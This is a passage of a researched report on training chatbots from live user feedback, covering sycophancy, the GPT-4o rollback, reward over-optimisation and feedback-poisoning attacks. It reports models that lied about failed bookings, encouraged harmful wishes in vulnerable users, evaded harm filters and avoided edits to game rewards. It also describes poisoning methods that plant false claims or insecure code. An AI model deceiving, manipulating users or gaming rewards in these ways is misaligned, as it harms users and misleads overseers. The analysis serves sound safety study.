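The numerator is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and the denominator is the probability that the older serving model gave to it. Suppose the serving model answered "30 days" 20% of the time and "60 days" 80% of the time, and training has since changed these figures to 30% and 70%. A logged "30 days" gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and a logged "60 days" gets 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Out of 1,000 logged answers, the 200 correct ones ("30 days") then count as 300 and the 800 wrong ones as 700, which is the split expected if the current model had written them.

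To compute the weight, the operator must know how probable the answer was when the user saw it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes production systems that record each action along with its probability.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. If the serving model gave an answer only 1% of the time and the current model gives it 30% of the time, each logged example of that answer counts 30 times, and so does any mistaken thumbs-up attached to it. Long answers make this worse because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more probable, the answer's weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

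Developers therefore cap the weights, which biases the estimate slightly but keeps a few records from dominating it. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on training a language model, sets limits of 0.2 and 5.0 and discards any sample more than one training step old. According to the economics survey, when YouTube once loosened its cap, one of its live metrics got 0.5% worse.

Too much staleness can ruin a training run. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, compared two runs that differed only in how many training steps passed before the model generating answers received new weights. The test score stayed near 0.30 with a lag of one step, but with a lag of eight it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14. They also note that the serving and training software can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, so some mismatch remains even with fresh data. Their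 remedy restricts updates more tightly for the tokens with the largest mismatch. With one version of it, the score on a mathematics competition was nearly the same at a lag of eight steps (34.8%) as at a lag of one (35.8%).

### Training beside a live agent

Cursor's cycle runs in rounds, but collection, scoring and training can also run continuously. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Users don't have to wait for training because four parts work independently: a server answers requests, the user's computer carries out the agent's actions, a judge model scores earlier answers, and a training program updates a separate copy of the weights. The system loads new weights into the answering server only at set points.

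When the user replies, the judge uses the reply to rate the agent's previous answer. It votes several times, and the majority determines a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also rewrites it as a short hint. The system then trains the model token by token, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, but uses the hint instead of the user's raw reply.

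Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, all played by a language model. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent, a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained after every 16 samples. The table gives the average number of sessions before its first reply met a user's wishes three sessions in a row, so lower is better:

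| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory system Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Memory system Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The model learned faster with both kinds of training than with either alone, probably because every reply can yield a score but few contain a correction. The combination clearly beat the memory systems only when the three users shared a model. When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than using a memory system.

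The preferences were easy ones. For instance, a grading response counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long. The experiment shows that the system works and that a model can pick up a habit within a dozen or so sessions, but it provides little evidence about real people, whose wishes are harder to state and sometimes change. The student and the teacher also share a model, so the student's complaints change the weights used to answer the teacher. More frequent updates leave less time for tests like Cursor's before someone uses the new weights.

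### Learning with frozen weights

An agent can write its corrections down instead of being trained on them. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a bank. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and then take the right actions in a database. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and its weights never changed.

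After each conversation, the agent reviewed what had happened and saved a rule of the form "when this situation occurs, do that", which it could search for in later conversations. In one version of the experiment, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent couldn't save anything during a conversation, which kept it from recording a confident mistake as fact.

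| Share of attempts that succeeded | No memory | Memory, success or failure only | Memory with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These averages include the first attempt, when the memory contained little useful information. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without memory, both models' scores stayed about the same across attempts.

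The rules also helped other models. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it could read the rules Claude Sonnet 5 had saved, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. An operator could therefore replace the model and keep much of what the old one had learned, which is impossible when the lessons are stored in the weights.

Memory was less dependable than these gains suggest. After Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The agent has to decide to search its memory, find the right rule and recognise that it applies. Changing the model's weights avoids these steps but doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

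Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The larger limitation is that the agent repeated the same 97 tasks, and every correction it received was right. Bank customers do ask the same things repeatedly, so the repetition is fairly realistic, but the test doesn't show how the agent would handle a new kind of request or a user who insists on the wrong notice period.

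*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, covers more varied work, with 120 professional tasks that each contain five successive assignments building on one another. Feedback after a failure and one chance to resubmit raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of models and agent software, all with frozen weights. Some of that gain comes from having a second try, so the lasting benefit of the feedback may be smaller. The best system completed 47.7% of the assignments.

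### What "real time" means here

Jackson and colleagues use "real-time RL" to mean training on real users' interactions rather than simulated ones, so the term describes the source of the data more than the speed of the updates. Suppose a programmer undoes one of Composer's edits at nine in the morning and explains what was wrong. Composer can use the explanation in its next reply, but its weights are still the same. The programmer's reaction is added to billions of tokens from other people. A checkpoint trained on this data might come out at about two in the afternoon, but the programmer's complaint may have had no noticeable influence on it.

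OpenClaw-RL can update its weights sooner, but only once it has collected 16 samples. That could take minutes with many users and much longer with one person who asks a few questions a day. In Composer 2's simulated training, where no real user is waiting for the result, Cursor can update the weights while the model is partway through a task, so a newer version finishes what an older one began.

Faster computers will shorten only part of the delay. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. The feedback should then be clearer, since people will be judging finished work, but training can't begin until they have looked at it.

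## Why honest feedback can make a model worse

Live feedback comes from the people a model is meant to serve, which is a good reason to use it. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI on heart reactions, point out that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. The case for learning from users rests on four premises:

1. Users give high ratings to answers they want.
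2. What they want when they rate an answer is also what serves them.
3. The users who rate speak for those who don't.
4. The reward used in training measures the rating and nothing else.

If all four premises were always true, a model that earned a higher reward would be a better model for everyone. Each is true much of the time. For instance, OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But each premise has exceptions, even when every user is honest, and training can push a model towards those exceptions because they are an easy way to raise the reward.

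### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

A user who has misread a contract may like an answer that agrees with the mistake better than one that corrects it. Researchers often measure sycophancy as agreement with the user, but agreeing with someone who is right is just accurate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer went along with it. The scale had seven steps, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied it to three datasets in which people had chosen between answers:

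| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People favoured agreement only slightly, and often when the user's claim was valid. The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims. On these, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one (−2.3).

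Chatbot Arena is the closest of these datasets to a live feedback stream because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. The figures for moral claims fit this explanation, but the datasets also differ in topics and instructions, so the figures can't establish the cause.

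Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. That is fair, but training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. Suppose two answers differ only in agreeableness and a model gives each half the time. Under the formula from the first section, training would raise the more agreeable answer's share to 67% with $\beta$ at 0.5, and to 97% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that data full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still teach a model to favor agreement in general.

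### Rating an answer before its consequences

Anna rates the summary of her contract when she reads it. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, she may find out weeks later, when her employer objects, and she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

*Who's in Charge?* draws on more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. It found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could lead them to a false belief, or in which they handed Claude a moral judgement or a personal decision.

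Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In some, users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Ratings for these conversations were well below average, but ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. This is probably because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, whereas people who have come to believe something false do not.

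These comparisons are between different conversations, so they don't establish that the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower. They do suggest that thumbs-up ratings are unreliable for detecting harm that users haven't noticed.

Some effects may also be too gradual to notice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports small but lasting effects on the median user, so the problem may not be limited to people in crisis.

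### People who don't rate

Few users rate anything, and the ratings are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. If a tenth of conversations were emotional and received hearts at ten times the rate of the others, they would supply 53% of all hearts. A model trained on those hearts would mainly learn what pleases people in emotional conversations, and it would use the same tone with someone who wants a contract summarised.

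Some people affected by an answer can't rate it because they aren't in the conversation. If a user asks for help threatening an employer, for example, only the user can rate the answer, not the employer. Users rarely react warmly when a model turns them down, so the classifier that Han and colleagues trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. They tried filtering such examples out of the classifier's training data, which helped only marginally, and then relied on a separate safety reward.

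### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes it had tested separately, including memory changes, fresher data and better use of feedback. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

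OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these rewards, but invented numbers can show how such a combination might go wrong. Suppose the original reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.25, and any two leave it ahead by 0.10. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, which testing the changes one at a time would not reveal.

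OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that staff called this candidate HH, and that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward, because it partly measured the same reactions that the reward had trained the model to earn.

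Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good results from users and chose to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

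The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users complained loudly, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

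The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, whose answers OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The rollback may therefore not have removed all of the sycophancy. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

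It is unclear how much of this was due to the thumbs. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons. Retraining the same model without the thumbs reward would give the clearest evidence, but OpenAI's account doesn't include such an experiment.

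OpenAI promised to change its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and offer some updates to volunteers first. It would also add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

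### What OpenAI has reported since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, but didn't explain the change. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it said this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. That is sometimes true, but HH had also raised daily returns, so this kind of measure would not have caught the problem in April.

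OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. The company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental distress by 65–80%.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In April, the most vocal users had complained about flattery, and now others were complaining about the loss of warmth, so an operator can't settle the matter by doing what users ask. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o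 on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). By then, 13 lawsuits over alleged harm to users were pending.

OpenAI now also measures emotional reliance and signs of distress in live conversations. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5.1 system card that these measurements indicate how common a problem is in real use, while its offline tests use very long conversations that are close to a worst case. A high failure rate in a difficult test therefore doesn't mean users often see the same failure.

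That distinction is useful in interpreting *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation. The researchers also checked whether models gave users validation when it was appropriate:

| Failure rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, ordinary instructions | 53.8% | 27.4% |
| Sycophancy, instructions to be factual | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Missing or poor validation, ordinary instructions | 0.9% | 0.9% |
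| Missing or poor validation, instructions to be factual | 25.5% | 15.5% |

The newer model did much better, but it still failed more than a quarter of the sycophancy tests. The rule models broke most often was to resist pressure from the user. Telling them to be factual almost eliminated sycophancy but made them worse at giving validation when it was deserved. With a more carefully written prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy tests and none of the validation tests, so the two goals are less opposed than they appear in the table.

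### Version 12 and over-optimisation

Even if ratings perfectly reflected what was good for everyone, training would use a reward model's estimates of those ratings, and these are least reliable for unusual answers. Over-optimisation happens when a developer trains so hard on the estimates that the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chat character has three possible replies. It gives a dull one 49% of the time, a good one 50% and a gushing one 1%. Their actual values to the user are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but overrates the gushing reply at 1.5. Applying the formula from the first section with a progressively weaker penalty $\beta$ gives these results:

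| Training | Good reply | Gushing reply | Average reward | Average actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 84% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 86% | 13% | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 25% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.50 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly replaces dull replies with good ones. Once few dull replies are left, further training mainly replaces good replies with gushing ones. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't show when training starts to make the model worse.

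Version 12 of Meta's social chat characters, the failed release described in the previous section, followed a similar pattern. Its reward-model scores on user traffic were unusually high, yet engagement depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The main reward came from annotators' rankings, so over-optimisation isn't specific to feedback from ordinary users and can happen with any reward model.

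After this failure, the team set its 65% limit on how often the reward model should prefer a new version, with about 60% as the ideal. The limit rules out versions that score too well, since small real improvements don't usually produce very large wins. The reward model somewhat overestimated even the versions that succeeded. Before the public launch, it put each new version's win rate over the last at 53.6% to 57.6%, while human judges preferred the new version only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time.

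Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This evidence for the rule is encouraging but limited, since it consists of one failure and three successes. The team also adjusted its annotation guidelines and data at the same time to reduce emoji use, which had shot up in versions 11 and 12. The 65% figure probably depends on Meta's reward model and on how much the chatbot changes between releases. Another operator could copy the method but would have to find its own limit.

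### How Composer avoided risky edits

As described earlier, Cursor's coding model, Composer, avoided lower rewards by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns $2p - 1$ on average, so asking earns more whenever $p$ is below 50%. Asking is sensible if the request is ambiguous, but this reward also favors asking when the request is clear and the task is hard, even though the user's answer won't help. If each question earned −0.4 instead, attempting an edit would earn more on average whenever its chance of success was above 30%.

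Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to avoid over-eager editing. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to edit less never reversed.

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but real programmers are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't happen, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but the dispute is about whether the reward captures what users want, and in Composer's case it didn't.

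Cursor's reply is strongest when users can recognise the failure quickly and their reaction is recorded somewhere other than the reward, such as on a chart that staff monitor. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a question can see at once that the edit is missing. The GPT-4o episode also gives Cursor some support, since users exposed the sycophancy within a weekend. But they did so through public complaints after the release, while the ratings and usage data beforehand had looked good. The reply is weakest when users can't see what went wrong, as with a bug that appears a month later or a false belief that feels like an insight.

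### Training on users who can be misled

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on what happens when users can't see a model's failure, or like it. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then used these ratings to adjust the model's weights with KTO, the method for unpaired labels described in the first section.

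In one of the four kinds of conversation, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do. In the other two, the model learned to leave out the risks when users asked for advice about trying something harmful, and to agree with even extreme political views. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds.

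The reward in this experiment was the simulated user's rating itself, so errors in a reward model can't explain the result. The chatbot raised its ratings by influencing the simulated users or withholding information from them.

Making every user easy to mislead is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of vulnerable and independent users. The vulnerable users had background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also occurred with cues other than a mention of gullibility.

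This selectivity makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users receive harmful answers, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores were the same before and after training.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, in which people had marked harmful answers as bad. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence.

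The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried giving this filter a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these answers because each could pass for friendly advice. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

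The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, and they concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also trained the chatbot on user ratings with few of the other rewards that companies use. Repeating the study on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

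### Newer tests

Later tests have generally found smaller effects. Meta's trial of heart reactions, described earlier, involved real users and kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The resulting model became warmer, less helpful and too quick to say goodbye. These are real problems, but much less serious than the deception in the booking experiment.

*Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test used 360 prompts written to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. The preference model chose the best of up to 32 sampled answers to each prompt, and the share of harmful choices changed little as the number of answers grew. The preference model therefore neither favoured such answers, as users' thumbs ratings appear to, nor selected against them. Picking the best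 of 32 answers is a milder test than many rounds of training, so training could still produce a stronger effect.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that could lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The researchers had picked values likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

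The effect was larger without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A previous conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised agreement, even if the conversation came from a different person, while a long, neutral text lowered it slightly. Memory features supply this kind of information in ordinary use. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, similar background details allowed the model to treat vulnerable users differently.

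## Deliberate manipulation of the feedback stream

As far as anyone knows, the users whose ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy were sincere. Other people had set out to corrupt a chatbot before companies trained chatbots with RLHF. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability", but didn't explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016).

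Users could make Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeat a sentence by telling it "repeat after me". According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay also learned these phrases and used them later, but Microsoft didn't say how the attack had worked. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning anything, because the sentence is in its context. Some of Tay's offensive replies were not repetitions, but they could have come from the rest of the conversation or from the data Microsoft used to build it. Tay is therefore weak evidence that strangers can change a chatbot's weights, though it is good evidence that they will try to corrupt one.

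### What an attacker controls

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of a feedback record (the prompt, the answer and the label) the attacker can choose:

| The attacker controls | Who is in this position | What they could do with a contract summary |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | A paid rater who judges conversations that the operator has picked | Mark the summary with the wrong notice period as the better one |
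| The prompt and the label | An ordinary user with a rating button | Steer the model into giving the wrong notice period, then press thumbs-up |
| The prompt, the answer and the label | A supplier of ready-made training data | Write a false summary and record it as the preferred answer |

These roles can overlap. Some of Meta's annotators also converse with the characters, so they choose prompts as well as labels. If an operator trains its model to imitate corrections that users type, those users are writing answers for the model to learn from, as a data supplier does.

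Someone who controls more of the record doesn't necessarily have more influence. At Meta, annotators' rankings affect training much more than users' thumbs do, so a dishonest annotator could do more damage with one label than a user could with a whole conversation. But the operator knows who its annotators are, whereas anyone can open a user account.

Early research mostly assumed an attacker who could alter the training data directly. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, pointed out that collecting training data from users' queries also gives ordinary users a way to poison a model.

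### Why user ratings seemed safe

Hillel and colleagues, whose *LLM Hypnosis* appeared in 2025, give three reasons why people have considered training on user ratings safe:

1. An operator combines the ratings of many users, so no single user has much influence.
2. Preference tuning changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not its knowledge.
3. Users can rate only what the model writes, so they can't put their own text into the training data.

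The researchers tested all three on small open models of about 7 billion parameters, mainly Zephyr-7B-beta. They trained it with KTO, the method for unpaired labels. Most of the training data were ordinary rated answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, which stood in for feedback from honest users. The main experiment used 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned.

The poisoned examples concerned two imaginary animals, the "wag" and the "drizzle". Each test question had two possible answers, one containing a false claim about an animal and one that an unpoisoned model would give. The attack succeeded on a question if, after training, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability. Before training, the model did this about 5% of the time.

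### Can preference tuning teach a false fact?

To test whether preference tuning affects only style, Hillel and colleagues first gave the attacker full control of the poisoned records, including the answers. After training, the model chose the false claim on 97% of the questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so an operator who relied on such a test would not have noticed anything wrong.

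This is strong evidence that preference tuning can affect what a model treats as true. But the model had learned nothing about these animals beforehand, so the claims had no earlier facts to replace. Replacing a fact that appeared thousands of times in its training data, such as the capital of France, would probably be harder.

### Can users make the model write the false answer?

An ordinary user can't write the model's recorded answers but can choose the prompts, and models will write false statements for many innocent reasons, such as a request for a short story. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim and sometimes an ordinary answer. The attacker then rewards the false claim when it appears, or penalises the ordinary answer.

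One might expect the model to learn only how to behave in that odd conversation. It can carry the claim over to other conversations because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose a small training step of size $\eta$ makes an answer $y$ more probable in the attacker's conversation $x$. The effect on the same answer in another user's conversation $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

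Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists how much the log-probability of the answer would change if each weight increased slightly. The product is large when the same weights affect the answer in the same way in both conversations, and close to zero when the answer depends on different weights in each. In two conversations about wags, the answer probably depends on many of the same weights.

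Honest feedback spreads in the same way. Training on Anna's correction makes the model better at reading other people's contracts only if the change carries over to their conversations. An operator who blocked this spread would also lose most of the benefit of learning from users.

An attacker who controlled only the prompts and ratings raised the share of questions on which the model chose the false claim from 5% to 51% with one variant of the attack and 65% with another, compared with 97% for an attacker who writes the answers. Preventing users from writing answers therefore gives some protection, but much less than one might expect.

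Hillel and colleagues also tried to make the model prefer code that skips a security check when connecting to a financial service. After training, the model preferred this code on 53% of questions, up from 3% or less. The experiment shows that the attack isn't limited to factual claims, but it is less useful for estimating what one user could do, because 40% of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned.

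### Do honest ratings drown out the attack?

To test dilution, Hillel and colleagues used four invented financial headlines as the false claims, including one about a sudden fall in the American stock market. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000. They trained 240 models for each combination, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the results.

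The models preferred the false headline 34% of the time even without poisoned examples, which the researchers attributed to the weakness of a small model. The figure rose to 73% when poisoned examples were added to 10,000 ordinary ones. The original paper appears to give the number of poisoned examples as 1,000, or 9% of the data, while the revised version gives it as only 100, or 1%. The smaller number fits better with the paper's other results, which include success rates of 75–87% with 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples.

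Adding thousands of ordinary ratings didn't neutralise the attack, but these ratings were unlikely to counteract it much. Zephyr had already trained on the same public dataset, and the researchers chose it partly because further training on it should have had little effect. The ordinary examples also covered unrelated topics, such as recipes and emails, so even ten thousand of them would not correct a false headline about a stock market crash.

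The experiment therefore tested dilution by unrelated ratings, not by ratings from people who disagree with the attacker. A real feedback stream would contain many honest conversations about Apple to dilute a false claim about it, but might contain none about a small local company, so dilution probably protects popular subjects much better than obscure ones.

One person can also have a large influence when ratings are scarce. The developers in the Google study gave only about 200 ratings in nine weeks. The main *LLM Hypnosis* experiment used 200 poisoned examples. An attacker who added that many ratings to the Google study would have supplied about half the total, unless the operator limited contributions per account. At a company with millions of ratings, 200 would be a tiny fraction.

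It is unclear whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned ratings or a certain share of the total. For training documents, an Anthropic study suggests that the number matters more. Fortune (2025) reports that a similar, small number of bad documents affected both small and large models, although the large models had trained on far more data. This result doesn't necessarily apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the study used text for the model to imitate and tested a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish.

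### Choosing a false sentence and writing one

The multiple-choice results overstate the effect the attack would have on most users. In open-ended tests, where the model had to write its own answer to a question such as "What is a wag?", training on the poisoned ratings barely changed how often it repeated invented facts.

Both results can be true. Suppose that, before training, a model writes a particular true sentence three times in a million answers and a particular false one once in a million. Training then makes the false sentence four times as probable. In a multiple-choice test that compares the two, the model now picks the false one, and the attack counts as a complete success. But a user who asks an open question will see the false sentence only four times in a million answers. Chat users almost always ask open questions, so the open-ended result is the better guide to what they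 would see.

For open-ended answers, Hillel and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to a fifth of its value in the multiple-choice experiments to prevent the model from collapsing. They made three passes through the data instead of one. The high multiple-choice figures therefore come from more aggressive training than the researchers considered safe for a model that had to write its own text. A company that releases a chatbot would have the same reason to avoid such aggressive training.

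GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers. It based 70% of each score on whether the answer repeated the false claim and 30% on subtler signs of influence, such as a negative bias towards the subject. An answer with only subtle signs could score at most 0.3, below the 0.4 needed to count as poisoned. The test might therefore have missed weaker influence, but an attacker who wanted users to read a specific false statement would have achieved very little.

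### A much weaker effect with DPO

With KTO, the attacker's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly affect the model's weights. Hillel and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, using the same model and the same proportions of poisoned data. This time the model chose the false claim in only 11% of the multiple-choice questions, and the claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

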